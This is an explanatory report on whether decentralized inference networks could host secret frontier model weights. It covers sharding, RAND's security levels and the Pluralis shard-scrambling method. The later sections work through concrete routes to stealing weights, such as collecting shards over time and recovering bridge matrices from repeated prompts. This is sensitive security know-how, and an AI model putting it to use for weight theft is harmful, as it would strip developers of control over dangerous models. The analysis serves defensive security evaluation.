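# Could decentralized inference networks safely host proprietary frontier model weights?

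## How decentralized inference works and what hosting a closed model would change

Inference means running a trained AI model to get answers. The big AI companies do this in data centers they own or rent. A decentralized inference network runs models on machines belonging to many unrelated people and companies, such as gamers with a spare graphics card, Mac owners and small server firms. Each machine is a node, and the person or company that owns and physically controls it is its operator. Some networks are permissionless, meaning anyone can add a node without giving a name or waiting for approval.

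Nearly all the models on these networks are open, meaning that the organisations that trained them have put the weights online for anyone to download. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a full copy can run the model and modify it. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights secret and sells or limits access to the model. Hosting a closed model on a decentralized network would mean running it on strangers' machines without letting the strangers keep a copy of the weights. Existing networks have had little need for this protection.

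### How a model produces text

This section uses GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, as a stand-in for a closed model. Its weights are open, so its full structure is public, and the section considers what would follow if they were secret. Most of the figures below come from SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, a reference page on the model.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GLM-5.2 has a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens. The software running the model turns each token of the text so far into a list of 6,144 numbers and passes these lists through 78 layers in order. Each layer is a stage of calculation with its own block of weights, and it turns each token's list into another of the same length. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. After the last layer, a final step gives every token in the vocabulary a probability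 of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes through all 78 layers. Each layer stores its results for earlier tokens, so it only has to process the newest one.

A language model must run its layers in order and finish each token before starting the next. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat this ordering as the central difficulty of running a model across the public internet in *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference*, a draft circulated at the Internet Engineering Task Force. Every handover between machines adds a delay, and the delays add up for each token.

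GLM-5.2 is also a mixture-of-experts model. In each of 75 layers, most of the weights are in 256 parallel blocks called experts, and each token uses only eight of these, plus one that always runs. This is why people quote two sizes for the model, 744 billion parameters (individual weights) in total and about 40 billion active per token. The machine-learning writer Raschka notes that the active figure comes from the technical report on the GLM-5 family, and SemiAnalysis found no separate figure for GLM-5.2. If each expert has the usual three matrices of 6,144 by 2,048 numbers, the experts hold roughly 725 billion parameters, or 97% of the model.

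At 16 bits per parameter, the precision of Z.ai's published files, the weights fill about 1.5 terabytes. Engineers routinely compress weights for inference, and at 4 bits per parameter the total is 372 GB (744 billion times half a byte). A real compressed copy, described on NVIDIA's developer forum in *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10*, takes about 365 GB and could fit on an ordinary laptop drive. The activations are far smaller, at 6,144 numbers of two bytes each, or about 12 kilobytes per token at each handover. Splitting a model over the internet is feasible because the machines send each other these activations while the weights stay where they are.

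The largest closed models may well be bigger than this, and the figures would increase accordingly. The Chinese developer Qwen already has an open model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to its name.

### Kinds of network

The simplest arrangement puts a complete model on every node. Darkbloom, a network from the company Eigen Labs, sends each request to a single Mac that runs the whole model, according to a survey of the field by the crypto research firm Delphi Digital (2026). Chutes does much the same with servers that use GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI work. It describes its operators, whom it calls miners, as "anonymous and permissionless". This arrangement requires each node to have enough memory for the whole model. GLM-5.2 takes up 372 GB, so it fits on the biggest Macs on Darkbloom's list, which have 512 GB, but not on a gaming card with 24 GB.

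Other networks therefore split the model into shards. A shard is a readable part of the weights, usually a block of consecutive layers, that one node holds. *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) pioneered this approach. A user's machine found a chain of nodes that together held all the layers, sent activations through the chain, picked a token from the result and repeated the process for the next token. The system ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. This would have required 44 consumer graphics cards with 8 GB of memory each, but compressing the weights to 8 bits reduced that to 22. On 14 real machines spread across Europe and North America, the system generated about 0.8 tokens per second.

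Faster descendants now exist. Parallax, from the company Gradient, can run a model on one machine, on a group of friends' machines or across a wide-area network. Mesh LLM pools spare machines in a similar way, and anyone can join its public mesh. McKelvey (2026), in *Mesh LLM*, describes three ways to handle a request. The user's own machine can run it, a peer that has the model loaded can run it, or the software can split a large model by layers, giving the first sixteen to one node, the next sixteen to another, and so on. Block's *Mesh LLM*, the project's code page, gives a different account for mixture-of-experts models, in which each node gets the parts that all tokens use plus some of the experts, and answers requests without help from other nodes. The difference would matter a good deal to the developer of a closed model, because a node with a few middle layers holds only a fragment,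 while a node with the common parts and some of the experts holds a cut-down model that already works.

*Shard*, by the pseudonymous developer leyten, splits GLM-5.2 across six GPUs in different parts of the United States. Each GPU holds 13 layers, or roughly 62 GB at 4 bits, and a seventh machine coordinates them without holding any layers. The model runs at about 30 tokens per second.

Relays never handle the weights. In the design described in OpenGradient's *Inference Node*, proxy nodes forward a user's request to Anthropic or OpenAI, whose own servers run the model. Other projects resell usage credits. Venice, a centralized AI service, gives holders of one of its crypto tokens a dollar of usage credit a day, and several small projects sell what the holders leave unused. Delphi Digital says these projects decentralize demand and settlement "but none of the compute". A decentralized network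 that lists a closed model may only be relaying requests to it, so anyone judging a proposal should check early whether the weights would move at all.

### What the networks serve today

Borzunov and colleagues stated that "all models we serve are already in open access". Their successors have mostly done the same. Eigen Labs' *Cost-efficient private AI inference* lists prices for two models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, both open. Gradient's team advertises support for more than 40 open models in Product Hunt's *Parallax by Gradient*. Mesh LLM's contributors also publish models already split into layers, such as *GLM-5.1-UD-Q3_K_S-layers*, a 337 GB package that anyone can download. They split models to save memory, not to keep anything secret.

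The live catalogue in Chutes' *Private inference* listed 18 models on 8 November 2026. The ten with prices all belong to families with published weights (Qwen, Gemma, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM). The other eight are listed with no context length and a price of zero, and the weights of one of them, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, may be unpublished. Qwen describes Qwen3.8-Max as its official hosted version of an open model, with extras such as image input. The catalogue doesn't show whether Chutes' miners hold the weights for that version or the entry is a relay or a placeholder. Even if miners do hold them, a thief would gain only the difference between the hosted version and a model that is free to download.

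Targon, a network run by the company Manifold, comes closer to an exception. In *Targon v6* (2025), Manifold invited developers to deploy "valuable proprietary AI models" on operators' machines, with the weights in a protected area of the hardware meant to shut the operator out. Manifold names no frontier model deployed this way, and in *Announcing TargonOS* (2026) it still wrote that "today's decentralized compute networks run fully public workloads". A customer could be running secret weights on Targon without telling anyone. Chutes also lets customers deploy custom models, so a private one is possible there in principle. OpenGradient promises private-model nodes, but under its plan anyone who wants to run a private model must start a node for it, which sounds more like self-hosting than trusting strangers.

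Most of these networks host models whose weights anyone can download for free, so an operator gains nothing by copying them, and nobody loses money if one does. Years of operation without a reported theft are therefore almost no evidence that a closed model would be safe.

The networks are also designed around public weights. In Petals, nodes come and go, and the remaining ones switch to whichever layers are short of capacity. This is sensible with open weights, but with a closed model each switch would give the operator another part of the weights, and an operator who kept switching might collect most of them. Mesh LLM's software fetches a model automatically when a node starts. A closed model would need another distribution method, and someone would have to decide each time who may receive which weights.

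### Prompts, proofs and weights

Decentralized inference projects may promise users that operators cannot read their prompts, or that the answer came from the model they paid for. Much more rarely, they promise developers that operators cannot read the weights. These promises are easy to confuse. An Anthropic paper on confidential inference distinguishes the model owner, the data owner who sends the input, and the service provider between them. In a decentralized network, many operators act as the service provider, and protecting users from them is a different problem from protecting developers.

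Most of the privacy claims concern prompts. Darkbloom's protections keep Mac owners from reading users' requests, which is useful even when the model is free. Splitting a model does little to protect prompts, because the nodes still have to compute on the activations. Borzunov and colleagues warned that whoever runs the first layers can recover the user's tokens, and leyten calls the leak from activations Shard's "number-one open problem".

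Proof of which model answered guards against a different fraud, in which an operator charges for a large model but runs a cheaper one. Another network, engy, publishes a fingerprint of each model's weights that anyone can recompute from the public files, and attaches a compact fingerprint of the activations to every answer. Chutes' central server has a node read its model files at a random point and checks the result against the original on Hugging Face, the main public library of models. Both methods depend on public weights. For a closed model, only the developer or an auditor with a copy could check, and users would have to trust the result. A node that passes has shown that it holds the right weights, which reassures the user but should worry the developer unless something else stops the operator from reading them.

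Keeping the weights secret gets the least attention. Wang and colleagues want their framework to detect wrong results, keep working when nodes fail, and penalise misbehaviour, but they do not list hiding the model from the nodes as an aim. Shard's slogan is that no node ever holds the whole model, but a single operator could own all six nodes and so hold every part of it.

### The hosting methods to be judged

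Four methods might allow a closed model to run on operators' machines while keeping the operators from obtaining it. The simplest gives each node a readable shard, as Shard does, and relies on nobody collecting all the shards. A variation keeps changing the shards so that those copied at different times do not fit together.

Secret-shared inference runs the model on secret shares of the weights and the user's input, so no single node receives anything readable. A secret share is a random-looking number that reveals nothing alone but gives the secret when combined with enough other shares. For example, a weight of 7 can be split between two nodes using arithmetic that wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12. One node receives a random number, 52, and the other receives 55. The two shares add up to 107, which wraps to 7. The method depends on non-collusion, the assumption that the holders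 of different shares do not combine them.

Attested hardware is a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and signs a statement of which code is running. The developer sends encrypted weights and, as Manifold describes for Targon, the key goes only to machines that pass the check. The operator may then have the whole model on the premises, so the developer relies on the chip to keep the operator from reading the weights. In 2022, Borzunov and colleagues named secure computation and protected hardware as possible future remedies for leaking prompts. Chutes and Targon now sell the protected hardware.

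## Setting the security standard

A closed model is safe on a decentralized network if nobody can steal it there and the developer keeps the control it has on its own servers. To make this definition testable, we need to know what a thief would gain from a copy and how well developers already protect their models.

### Why one copy is enough

A developer that sells access to a model can revoke that access. In April 2026 Anthropic received a tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They had used it on models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors never had the weights, so they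 couldn't use the models without the key.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND explains that someone who steals a model's weights needs only two more things to use them. They need computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and they need the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which they may be able to work out from the weights. The stolen copy runs without any connection to the developer, and the thief can duplicate it as often as they like. The developer can't recall it, even after finding out who took it.

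Stealing a model's weights can also free the thief from its safeguards. *AI Security Priorities (2026)*, a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove the safeguards trained into a model and redistribute the result at scale. Other safeguards are separate from the weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which is available by invitation only, but has more filters around it to block dangerous requests, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5.

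RAND counts at least one, and possibly two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their day, from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025, so it presumably doesn't count those leaks as thefts. The small number of known cases is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

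Each additional copy of the weights increases the chance of a leak. If 100 operators each hold a full copy, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 operators, it is over 99.99%. The 1% is only illustrative, but the calculation shows why a network can't offset one bad operator with many honest ones.

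Customers can also imitate a model by training another one on its answers. RAND counts this as a way to steal a model, but it is possible wherever a developer sells access, so this risk doesn't help in choosing a host.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways attackers could reach a model's weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and gave examples of the measures each would need.

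| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Cloud providers' data centers, basic access control |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centers, weights on servers only, monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and insiders | Dedicated machines for the weights, sweeps for intruders and hidden devices, two independent layers of security |
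| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can each run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise | Storage on a completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top secret material, eight independent layers |

RAND offers these measures as benchmarks, not a complete standard. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

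For a decentralized network, the step from SL2 to SL3 matters most, because SL2 does not cover insider threats. An operator has at least as much physical access to a node as a data center employee has to a server, so meeting SL2 would not mean that a network is secure against its own operators. Even SL2 calls for guarded buildings and a limited number of monitored systems holding the weights, and a gaming PC in someone's home provides neither. To compensate, a permissionless network would need a technical method that keeps the weights unreadable, or useless, to the machine's owner.

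Some of the stronger defences also become pointless on a decentralized network, where a thief may already have the weights on their own hardware. Frontier weights can fill terabytes, so a data center can limit how fast data leaves, which gives its operator a chance to notice a theft in progress. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration (2025)* adds checks on a model's output, intended to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

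### What developers meet today

The leading developers are not at the top of RAND's scale either. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes the report in detail and includes Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the story.

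Anthropic's own statements are close to it, though. By Faisal's account, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report puts two kinds of attacker "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states using new combinations of zero-days (software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about). Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the bar of protecting against them.

This fits what Anthropic has promised. In February it rewrote its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it last updated in May. The new version separates Anthropic's own safety roadmap from its recommendations for the industry. The clearest list of attackers is in the earlier version, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*: criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted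 techniques. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from that standard, where previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. "Sophisticated insiders" included any insider with persistent access to systems that process the weights. A node operator may not formally be an insider, but has that kind of access.

Elsewhere, some developers promise protection against criminal syndicates and insiders, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and others have made no public security commitments. Attackers don't always need state backing to break in. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI. Breaching a company's systems doesn't necessarily give attackers access to its weights, but it is a step toward reaching them.

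A decentralized network shouldn't have to be more secure than the developer, but its copies of the weights would add to the risk from the developer's own copies. SL3 is meant to stop attackers such as criminals and insiders, who are also the people most able to exploit open membership. A reasonable minimum for a frontier model is therefore SL3, with the network's operators counted as possible attackers. If a stolen model could help someone kill large numbers of people, SL4 or SL5 would be a better target, which would also rule out today's ordinary hosts.

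### Hosts that developers already accept

Closed weights already run on machines their developers don't own. Amazon and Google host Anthropic's models in their clouds, and Microsoft hosts OpenAI's. OpenAI has also installed a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and Google offers its Gemini models on servers in customers' own buildings. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies, describes private deployments as common in finance, healthcare and government. In these deployments, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits.

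The developer knows who these hosts are and can choose them. Its contract can require audits, restrict access and set damages, and a large cloud company has the assets to pay those damages and other customers to lose. The controls a developer could ask for include those in RAND's benchmarks, such as visitor logs and a review of each supplier's security at SL2, and a programme to detect disloyal staff at SL3.

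Anthropic published its own list of planned controls in October 2024, when many of them were already in place. Staff who need the weights get temporary access after they give a reason, use a hardware security device and get a colleague's approval. Anthropic also planned to use fake weights as bait for intruders.

A cloud company can still be a threat. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post from November 2025, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. The concern is that a senior executive at a cloud company could physically tamper with a server to extract the weights. An Anthropic employee replied that they thought the company was well protected against partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. They did not resolve the disagreement. But even such an executive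 would have to get past guards, logs and colleagues, and would put the cloud company's business with every AI developer at risk.

An anonymous operator has no such obstacles. They own the machine and can spend months at home attaching probes to it, unobserved. If an attempt destroys the hardware, they can buy another machine. A network might confiscate the deposit of an operator it catches cheating, but on a permissionless network the same person can rejoin under a new name. They may have joined only to steal the model. They may also live in a country whose intelligence services can seize the machine, and RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries where those services have a history of domestic operations.

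Security researchers have given this kind of host little attention. Zhou and colleagues sort attackers into six classes, one of which consists of providers and intermediaries that read customers' data, substitute a different model or misreport usage. These attackers don't typically aim to steal the weights, since the provider normally owns or licenses the model.

A network could check its operators' identities, sign contracts with them and inspect their premises. These steps would improve security, but the network would no longer be permissionless, and the developer should then compare it with other small cloud companies.

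### Five tests

A proposal to host a frontier model should pass all of these:

1. A single operator cannot read the weights. The test assumes that the operator owns the node, has a well-equipped laboratory and is in no hurry. A method that gives the operator a readable part of the model passes only if that part is of little use, both on its own and as a head start on rebuilding the rest.

2. A plausible coalition cannot read them either. A coalition may be several operators working together, one person with many nodes, or a hacker who has broken into other people's. The proposal should say how many nodes would have to combine and what it would cost to buy, bribe or hack that many. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *AI Security Priorities*, so a thief could spend a great deal and still come out ahead. At $10,000 per node, $100 million buys 10,000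 nodes.

3. Speed and cost are usable. Someone reading 240 words a minute gets through about five tokens a second, which is a sensible minimum for chat. The 0.8 tokens per second that Petals managed would fail, and Shard's 30 would pass. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer need more, since 10,000 tokens at five per second take over half an hour. The full cost, including any security overhead, has to be low enough that customers would choose the network over the developer's usual hosts.

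4. The developer can control use. It must be able to decide who may use the model, filter dangerous requests and investigate abuse. Operators must have no way to run the model on requests that skip these checks.

5. The developer can withdraw the model. It must be able to stop every node from running it, including nodes whose operators refuse to cooperate or have altered the software. Anthropic's 90 minutes is a useful comparison, and a network that needs weeks would fail.

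The last two tests depend on the first two, because someone with a readable copy can ignore both the filters and the withdrawal.

Some of these requirements could be looser for an older or less capable closed model. The best way to judge is to compare it with models people can already download. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public, and nearly the same is true of a closed model that is no better than the open ones. For such a model, it may be enough that assembling a coalition would cost more than the model can still earn. Controls on use could be limited to making sure that customers pay, since anyone planning harm has a free alternative, and withdrawal could take days. Low speed is acceptable for any model when the job can run overnight.

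The first test is the least flexible. If any single operator can copy the weights, the developer has in effect published them, and might as well release them openly and get the credit. The model's age alone is also a poor guide to how much harm a leak would do. An old model's weights may reveal design choices that its successors still use, and a model that is safe to sell with filters may be dangerous without them. The developer should therefore remove the model's safeguards before comparing it with open models, since a thief would remove them too.

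## Splitting the readable weights among nodes

Giving each node a readable shard is the fastest of the four hosting methods, and Shard does this with an open model. Pluralis Research, a decentralized training company, has developed the variation in which the shards keep changing.

### One token's trip through Shard

In leyten's June 2026 run of GLM-5.2, a coordinator in Washington state sent each new token to a node in Nevada, which turned it into activations, ran the first 13 layers and sent the result to a node in Texas for the next 13. Three more nodes, including one in Minnesota and one in Missouri, ran the next 39 layers. A node in Utah ran the last 13 and picked the next token. The coordinator then added that token to the text and repeated the process.

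Every transfer crosses the public internet. Round trips between neighbouring machines took 22 to 75 ms, so a message needed roughly 11 to 38 ms one way. Only one node can process the token at a time, while the other five wait. In this setup, the model produced 1.87 tokens per second, or one every 535 ms.

### Hiding the delay

Shard reduces the delay with draft-and-verify (or speculative) decoding. The coordinator uses a much smaller model, GLM-4-9B, to predict the next few tokens, then sends all the predictions through the six nodes together. GLM-5.2 can compute its own token for every position in a single pass, much as it does when reading a prompt. The coordinator keeps the predictions before the first that differs from GLM-5.2's, and uses GLM-5.2's token at that position.

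Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the small model predicts "Paris, which lies on". If GLM-5.2 would also have produced "Paris", the comma and "which", but then "sits" instead of "lies", the coordinator keeps the first three tokens and adds "sits", so one trip produces four tokens. The text is exactly what GLM-5.2 would have produced alone, because Shard always takes the most probable token. Many services instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. For these services, *Delay-Adaptive Speculation Control for Low-Latency Edge-Cloud LLM Inference* (2026) describes an acceptance rule that provably preserves the large model's probabilities.

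The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. On a set of programming problems, the first guesses from Red Hat AI's *GLM 5.2 speculator.dspark*, a different draft model from Shard's, were accepted 77.8% of the time, the second 59.1% and the third 44.6%. The rate falls because one wrong guess invalidates every guess after it. Three guesses at those rates give about 2.8 tokens per pass, including the one that GLM-5.2 generates itself.

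In Shard, drafting alone raised the speed only from 1.87 to 1.99 tokens per second. One likely reason is that GLM-4-9B took almost 50 ms for each guess, which used up much of the time drafting saved. Answers were also still returning through the chain of nodes, for a total of 12 hops. When leyten had the Utah node reply directly to the coordinator, the trip fell to seven hops and the speed rose to 2.94 tokens per second.

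The biggest improvement came from overlapping the trips. The coordinator kept drafting and sending new batches of guesses while earlier ones were still being checked, so each node could work on a different batch at the same time. A wrong guess wastes the batches sent after it, but when the guesses are good, tokens come out as fast as the machines can process them, however long each trip takes. This brought the speed to 16.6 tokens per second and cut the network's share of the running time to about 5%.

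By then the draft model took 94% of the time. It spent much of that launching many small operations on the graphics card, so leyten recorded the sequence once and replayed it for each guess. The time per guess fell from 49.7 to 13.1 ms, and the whole system reached about 30 tokens per second.

*Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple formula for the gain from drafting without overlap. With N nodes, a computing time of t₀ per token and a delay of t₁ on each link, producing k tokens one by one takes k(t₀ + (N − 1)t₁). If one trip through the nodes confirms all k, it takes kt₀ + (N − 1)t₁, because the network delay occurs only once. For four tokens on seven nodes, with 50 ms of computing per token and 25 ms per link, the time falls from 800 to 350 ms. The paper's measured speedups reached about 2.6 times, though on models with 8 billion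 parameters and fast data-center links. The formula leaves out drafting time, which became Shard's main bottleneck.

Shard's 30 tokens per second comes from a small test in which seven machines served a single stream of text to one reader. For comparison, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B* ranks data-center hardware running the model's successor at 125 tokens per second per user.

Serving many users over the internet is harder because the guesses add traffic. One token and seven guesses produce about 98 KB of activations per handover, which a 100 Mbps connection sends in 8 ms. With 50 users at once, the handover takes 0.4 seconds. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) describes BloomBee, a system that turns drafting off when the connection is too slow for the guesses to help.

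Speed also depends on where the machines are. In a second test, leyten ran OpenAI's open GPT-OSS 120B on three gaming cards, and moving the coordinator closer to them raised the speed from 28.8 to about 40 tokens per second. A permissionless network can't count on its nodes being so well placed.

### What the operators can read

Shard encrypts the traffic between nodes so that eavesdroppers can't read it. But each node needs its 13 layers in usable form, so its operator can copy them to disk in minutes. Together, the operators of all six blocks have the whole model, apart from the small tables that convert tokens to activations and back.

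Colluding nodes don't need to hold the blocks at the same time. Suppose a network splits a model into six blocks, keeps four copies of each, and every hour randomly picks 24 nodes from a large pool to hold them. An attacker who controls 0.1% of the pool has a 0.4% chance per hour of receiving any particular block. After 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the attacker has about a 90% chance of having collected all six. If the network doesn't reassign nodes, the attacker can leave and rejoin under new names to get new assignments. Readable shards therefore fail the coalition test on any permissionless network.

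### Changing the shards

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to stop this piece-by-piece theft. Long and colleagues work at Pluralis, and they want people who train a model together to be able to earn money from it, which is hard if any of them can take a copy. They first presented the method in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

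Consider two neighbouring nodes, A and B. As its last step, A multiplies a list of numbers h by a weight matrix V and sends the result to B. B's first step is to multiply what it receives by its own matrix U. Together they compute hVU. Now take a random matrix T and its inverse T⁻¹, which cancel when multiplied together. Inserting the two between V and U changes nothing:

hVU = hV(TT⁻¹)U = h(VT)(T⁻¹U)

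A replaces V with VT, B replaces U with T⁻¹U, and both delete T. The model gives the same answers, but the activations passing between A and B are now scrambled, and B's new weights work only with activations scrambled in that way. The nodes later repeat this with a new T.

Suppose V and U are single numbers, 3 and 5, so that VU is 15. If the first T is 2, A holds 6 and B holds 2.5, and the product is still 15. If the second T is 4, A holds 24 and B holds 0.625, which also multiply to 15. A thief who copied A after the first change and B after the second has 6 and 0.625, whose product is 3.75, and needs the missing factor of 4 to recover 15. In a real model, the missing factor is a large matrix. A thief who copied A after change 3 and B after change 8 needs the product T₄T₅T₆T₇T₈, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix.

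Both nodes have to know the latest T to apply it, so a thief who copied A just before a change and B just after could use T to fit the two together. To prevent this, Long and colleagues make newcomers wait for two changes before receiving a shard.

The scheme is stronger for language models because each layer adds its output to its input, so the input also has to be converted from the old scrambling to the new one. Long and colleagues convert it with an extra matrix that depends on the random matrices at both ends of the shard. They conclude that a thief must copy all the shards within three consecutive changes, because a shard has to match both its neighbours.

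### Accuracy and overhead

The random matrices cancel exactly in theory, but computers round numbers, and the errors build up. Long and colleagues made 10,000 changes to two small open models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. With 32-bit numbers, the models' predictions barely changed. With the 16-bit formats common in inference, the errors eventually made the models unusable. The researchers solved this by keeping a high-precision copy on disk, making the changes to that copy, and then rounding it for the graphics card. They mostly used random matrices that rotate or reflect lists of numbers without stretching them, because errors can grow exponentially with other kinds.

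With a change every 30 seconds, the Llama model needed 3% more time, 0.1% more bandwidth and 10% more graphics memory. At that rate, 10,000 changes last about three and a half days. These results come from a simulation on a single machine.

GLM-5.2's activations are three times as long as the Llama model's, so producing each random matrix takes about 27 times as much work. The matrix has 38 million entries and takes up 302 MB at the 64-bit precision that Long and colleagues use. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 24 seconds out of every 30. The two nodes could avoid this transfer by sharing a short random seed and each generating the same matrix from it. None of this overhead looks like an obstacle in itself, and in principle the method could run alongside drafting and keep most of Shard's speed.

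### The odds of collecting a full set

Long and colleagues estimate an attacker's expected number of successes as (T − 2)(3pR)^S, where T is the number of changes, p is the attacker's share of the nodes, R is the number of copies of each shard and S is the number of shards. Each copy of a shard has probability p of being on an attacker's node. Over three consecutive changes the attacker has 3R chances to get a particular shard, so the probability of getting it is about 3pR. The attacker needs all S shards, so the probability of success is about (3pR)^S for each run of three consecutive changes, and there are T − 2 such runs.

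A change every 30 seconds for a year gives T = 1,051,200. With six shards and four copies of each, the results are:

| Attacker's share of nodes | Machines needed in a network of 6,000 | Expected full sets per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 0.000003 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 60 | 3 |
| 2% | 120 | 200 |

Doubling the attacker's share multiplies the expected successes by 64. At $10,000 per machine, 120 machines cost $1.2 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The formula slightly overstates the risk when p is large, but Long and colleagues' exact version still gives about 105 successes for the 2% attacker, or two a week.

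The reassuring result for the smallest attacker depends on nearly all the nodes being idle. Four copies of six shards occupy 24 machines, leaving 5,976 idle. Long and colleagues expect a valuable model to attract far more operators than it needs, but the network would have to pay the idle ones or lose them. If all 6,000 machines served the model, an attacker with six machines would hold all six shards in about one of every 65 random assignments.

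The method does nothing against a coalition that holds all the shards at once, because shards held at the same moment fit together without repair. Six dishonest operators are enough if they hold the right shards, although Long and colleagues say that security weakens if a large portion of the participants are dishonest.

The formula also assumes that every change randomly reassigns the nodes. That is too pessimistic, because a node with a one-gigabit-per-second connection would need over eight minutes to download a new 62 GB shard. Long and colleagues recommend letting nodes keep their shards. If the network reassigned them once a day, the 2% attacker would hold a full set an average of 0.00008 times a year.

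An attacker doesn't need to hold all the shards on the same day. The protocol tells operators to delete each random matrix after use, but a dishonest operator can keep it. (Comparing two copies of the same shard from different dates would also reveal the missing matrix.) For example, an attacker could keep three machines on the first, third and fifth shards while a fourth machine visits the second, fourth and sixth in turn over several months. The attacker could then use the saved matrices to convert the shards to a common date, so that all six fit together.

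Long and colleagues' formula doesn't account for this. Under daily reassignment, the 2% attacker only needs to hold each pair of neighbouring shards together on at least one day of the year, and has about a 56% chance of doing so for all five pairs.

### Repairing shards that don't match

A thief with mismatched shards may also be able to work out the bridge matrices from activations. If the same text passes a boundary at two different times, the second set of activations equals the first multiplied by the bridge matrix. With GLM-5.2, activations for 6,144 sufficiently varied tokens would be enough to solve for the matrix. Long and colleagues acknowledge this attack but call it impractical, because inputs vary and the network sends them to different copies of the model at random. They also consider an attacker who feeds false activations into the network, but say honest nodes could detect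 these.

Their first answer is more convincing for training than for inference. During inference, the thief can also be a customer and send the same long prompt as often as necessary. With four copies of the model, about one request in four would pass through the thief's node, which could recognise the prompt by its length. Chat services often put the same long instructions in front of every request, so the thief might not have to send anything. If this works, the thief needs only one shard at a time, and the chance of success is again the same as for ordinary readable shards, about 90% in six weeks for an attacker with 0.1% of the nodes. Long and colleagues did not test this attack. A network could add random text to the start of each prompt to make the match less exact, but it's unclear whether that would be enough.

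Chen, Merullo and colleagues fitted similar maps between two different models by comparing their activations on the same text (*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, 2025). They fed activations from the middle of GPT-2 small into the later layers of the larger GPT-2 medium. The combined model's prediction error was 3.08, close to GPT-2 small's 3.07 but worse than GPT-2 medium's 2.77. The thief's job should be easier, because an exact map exists between two scrambled versions of one model but not between these two models.

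Long and colleagues tested repair by further training. They scrambled the Llama model at every boundary between layers and joined pieces from different times. The result was no better than a model with random weights. They then trained it until its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, fell to 20, roughly that of Meta's original. This took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch to the same level. Reaching a stricter target of 17 took about 80%.

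There are reasons to doubt that the 60% figure would hold for a frontier model. If it did, a thief would save too little to bother. But the figure is relative to a training run of at most 20 billion tokens, and 60% of that is a tiny fraction of the trillions Meta used to train the original. Perplexity on web text is also a poor measure of whether the repaired model recovered the original's other abilities, which someone stealing a frontier model would want.

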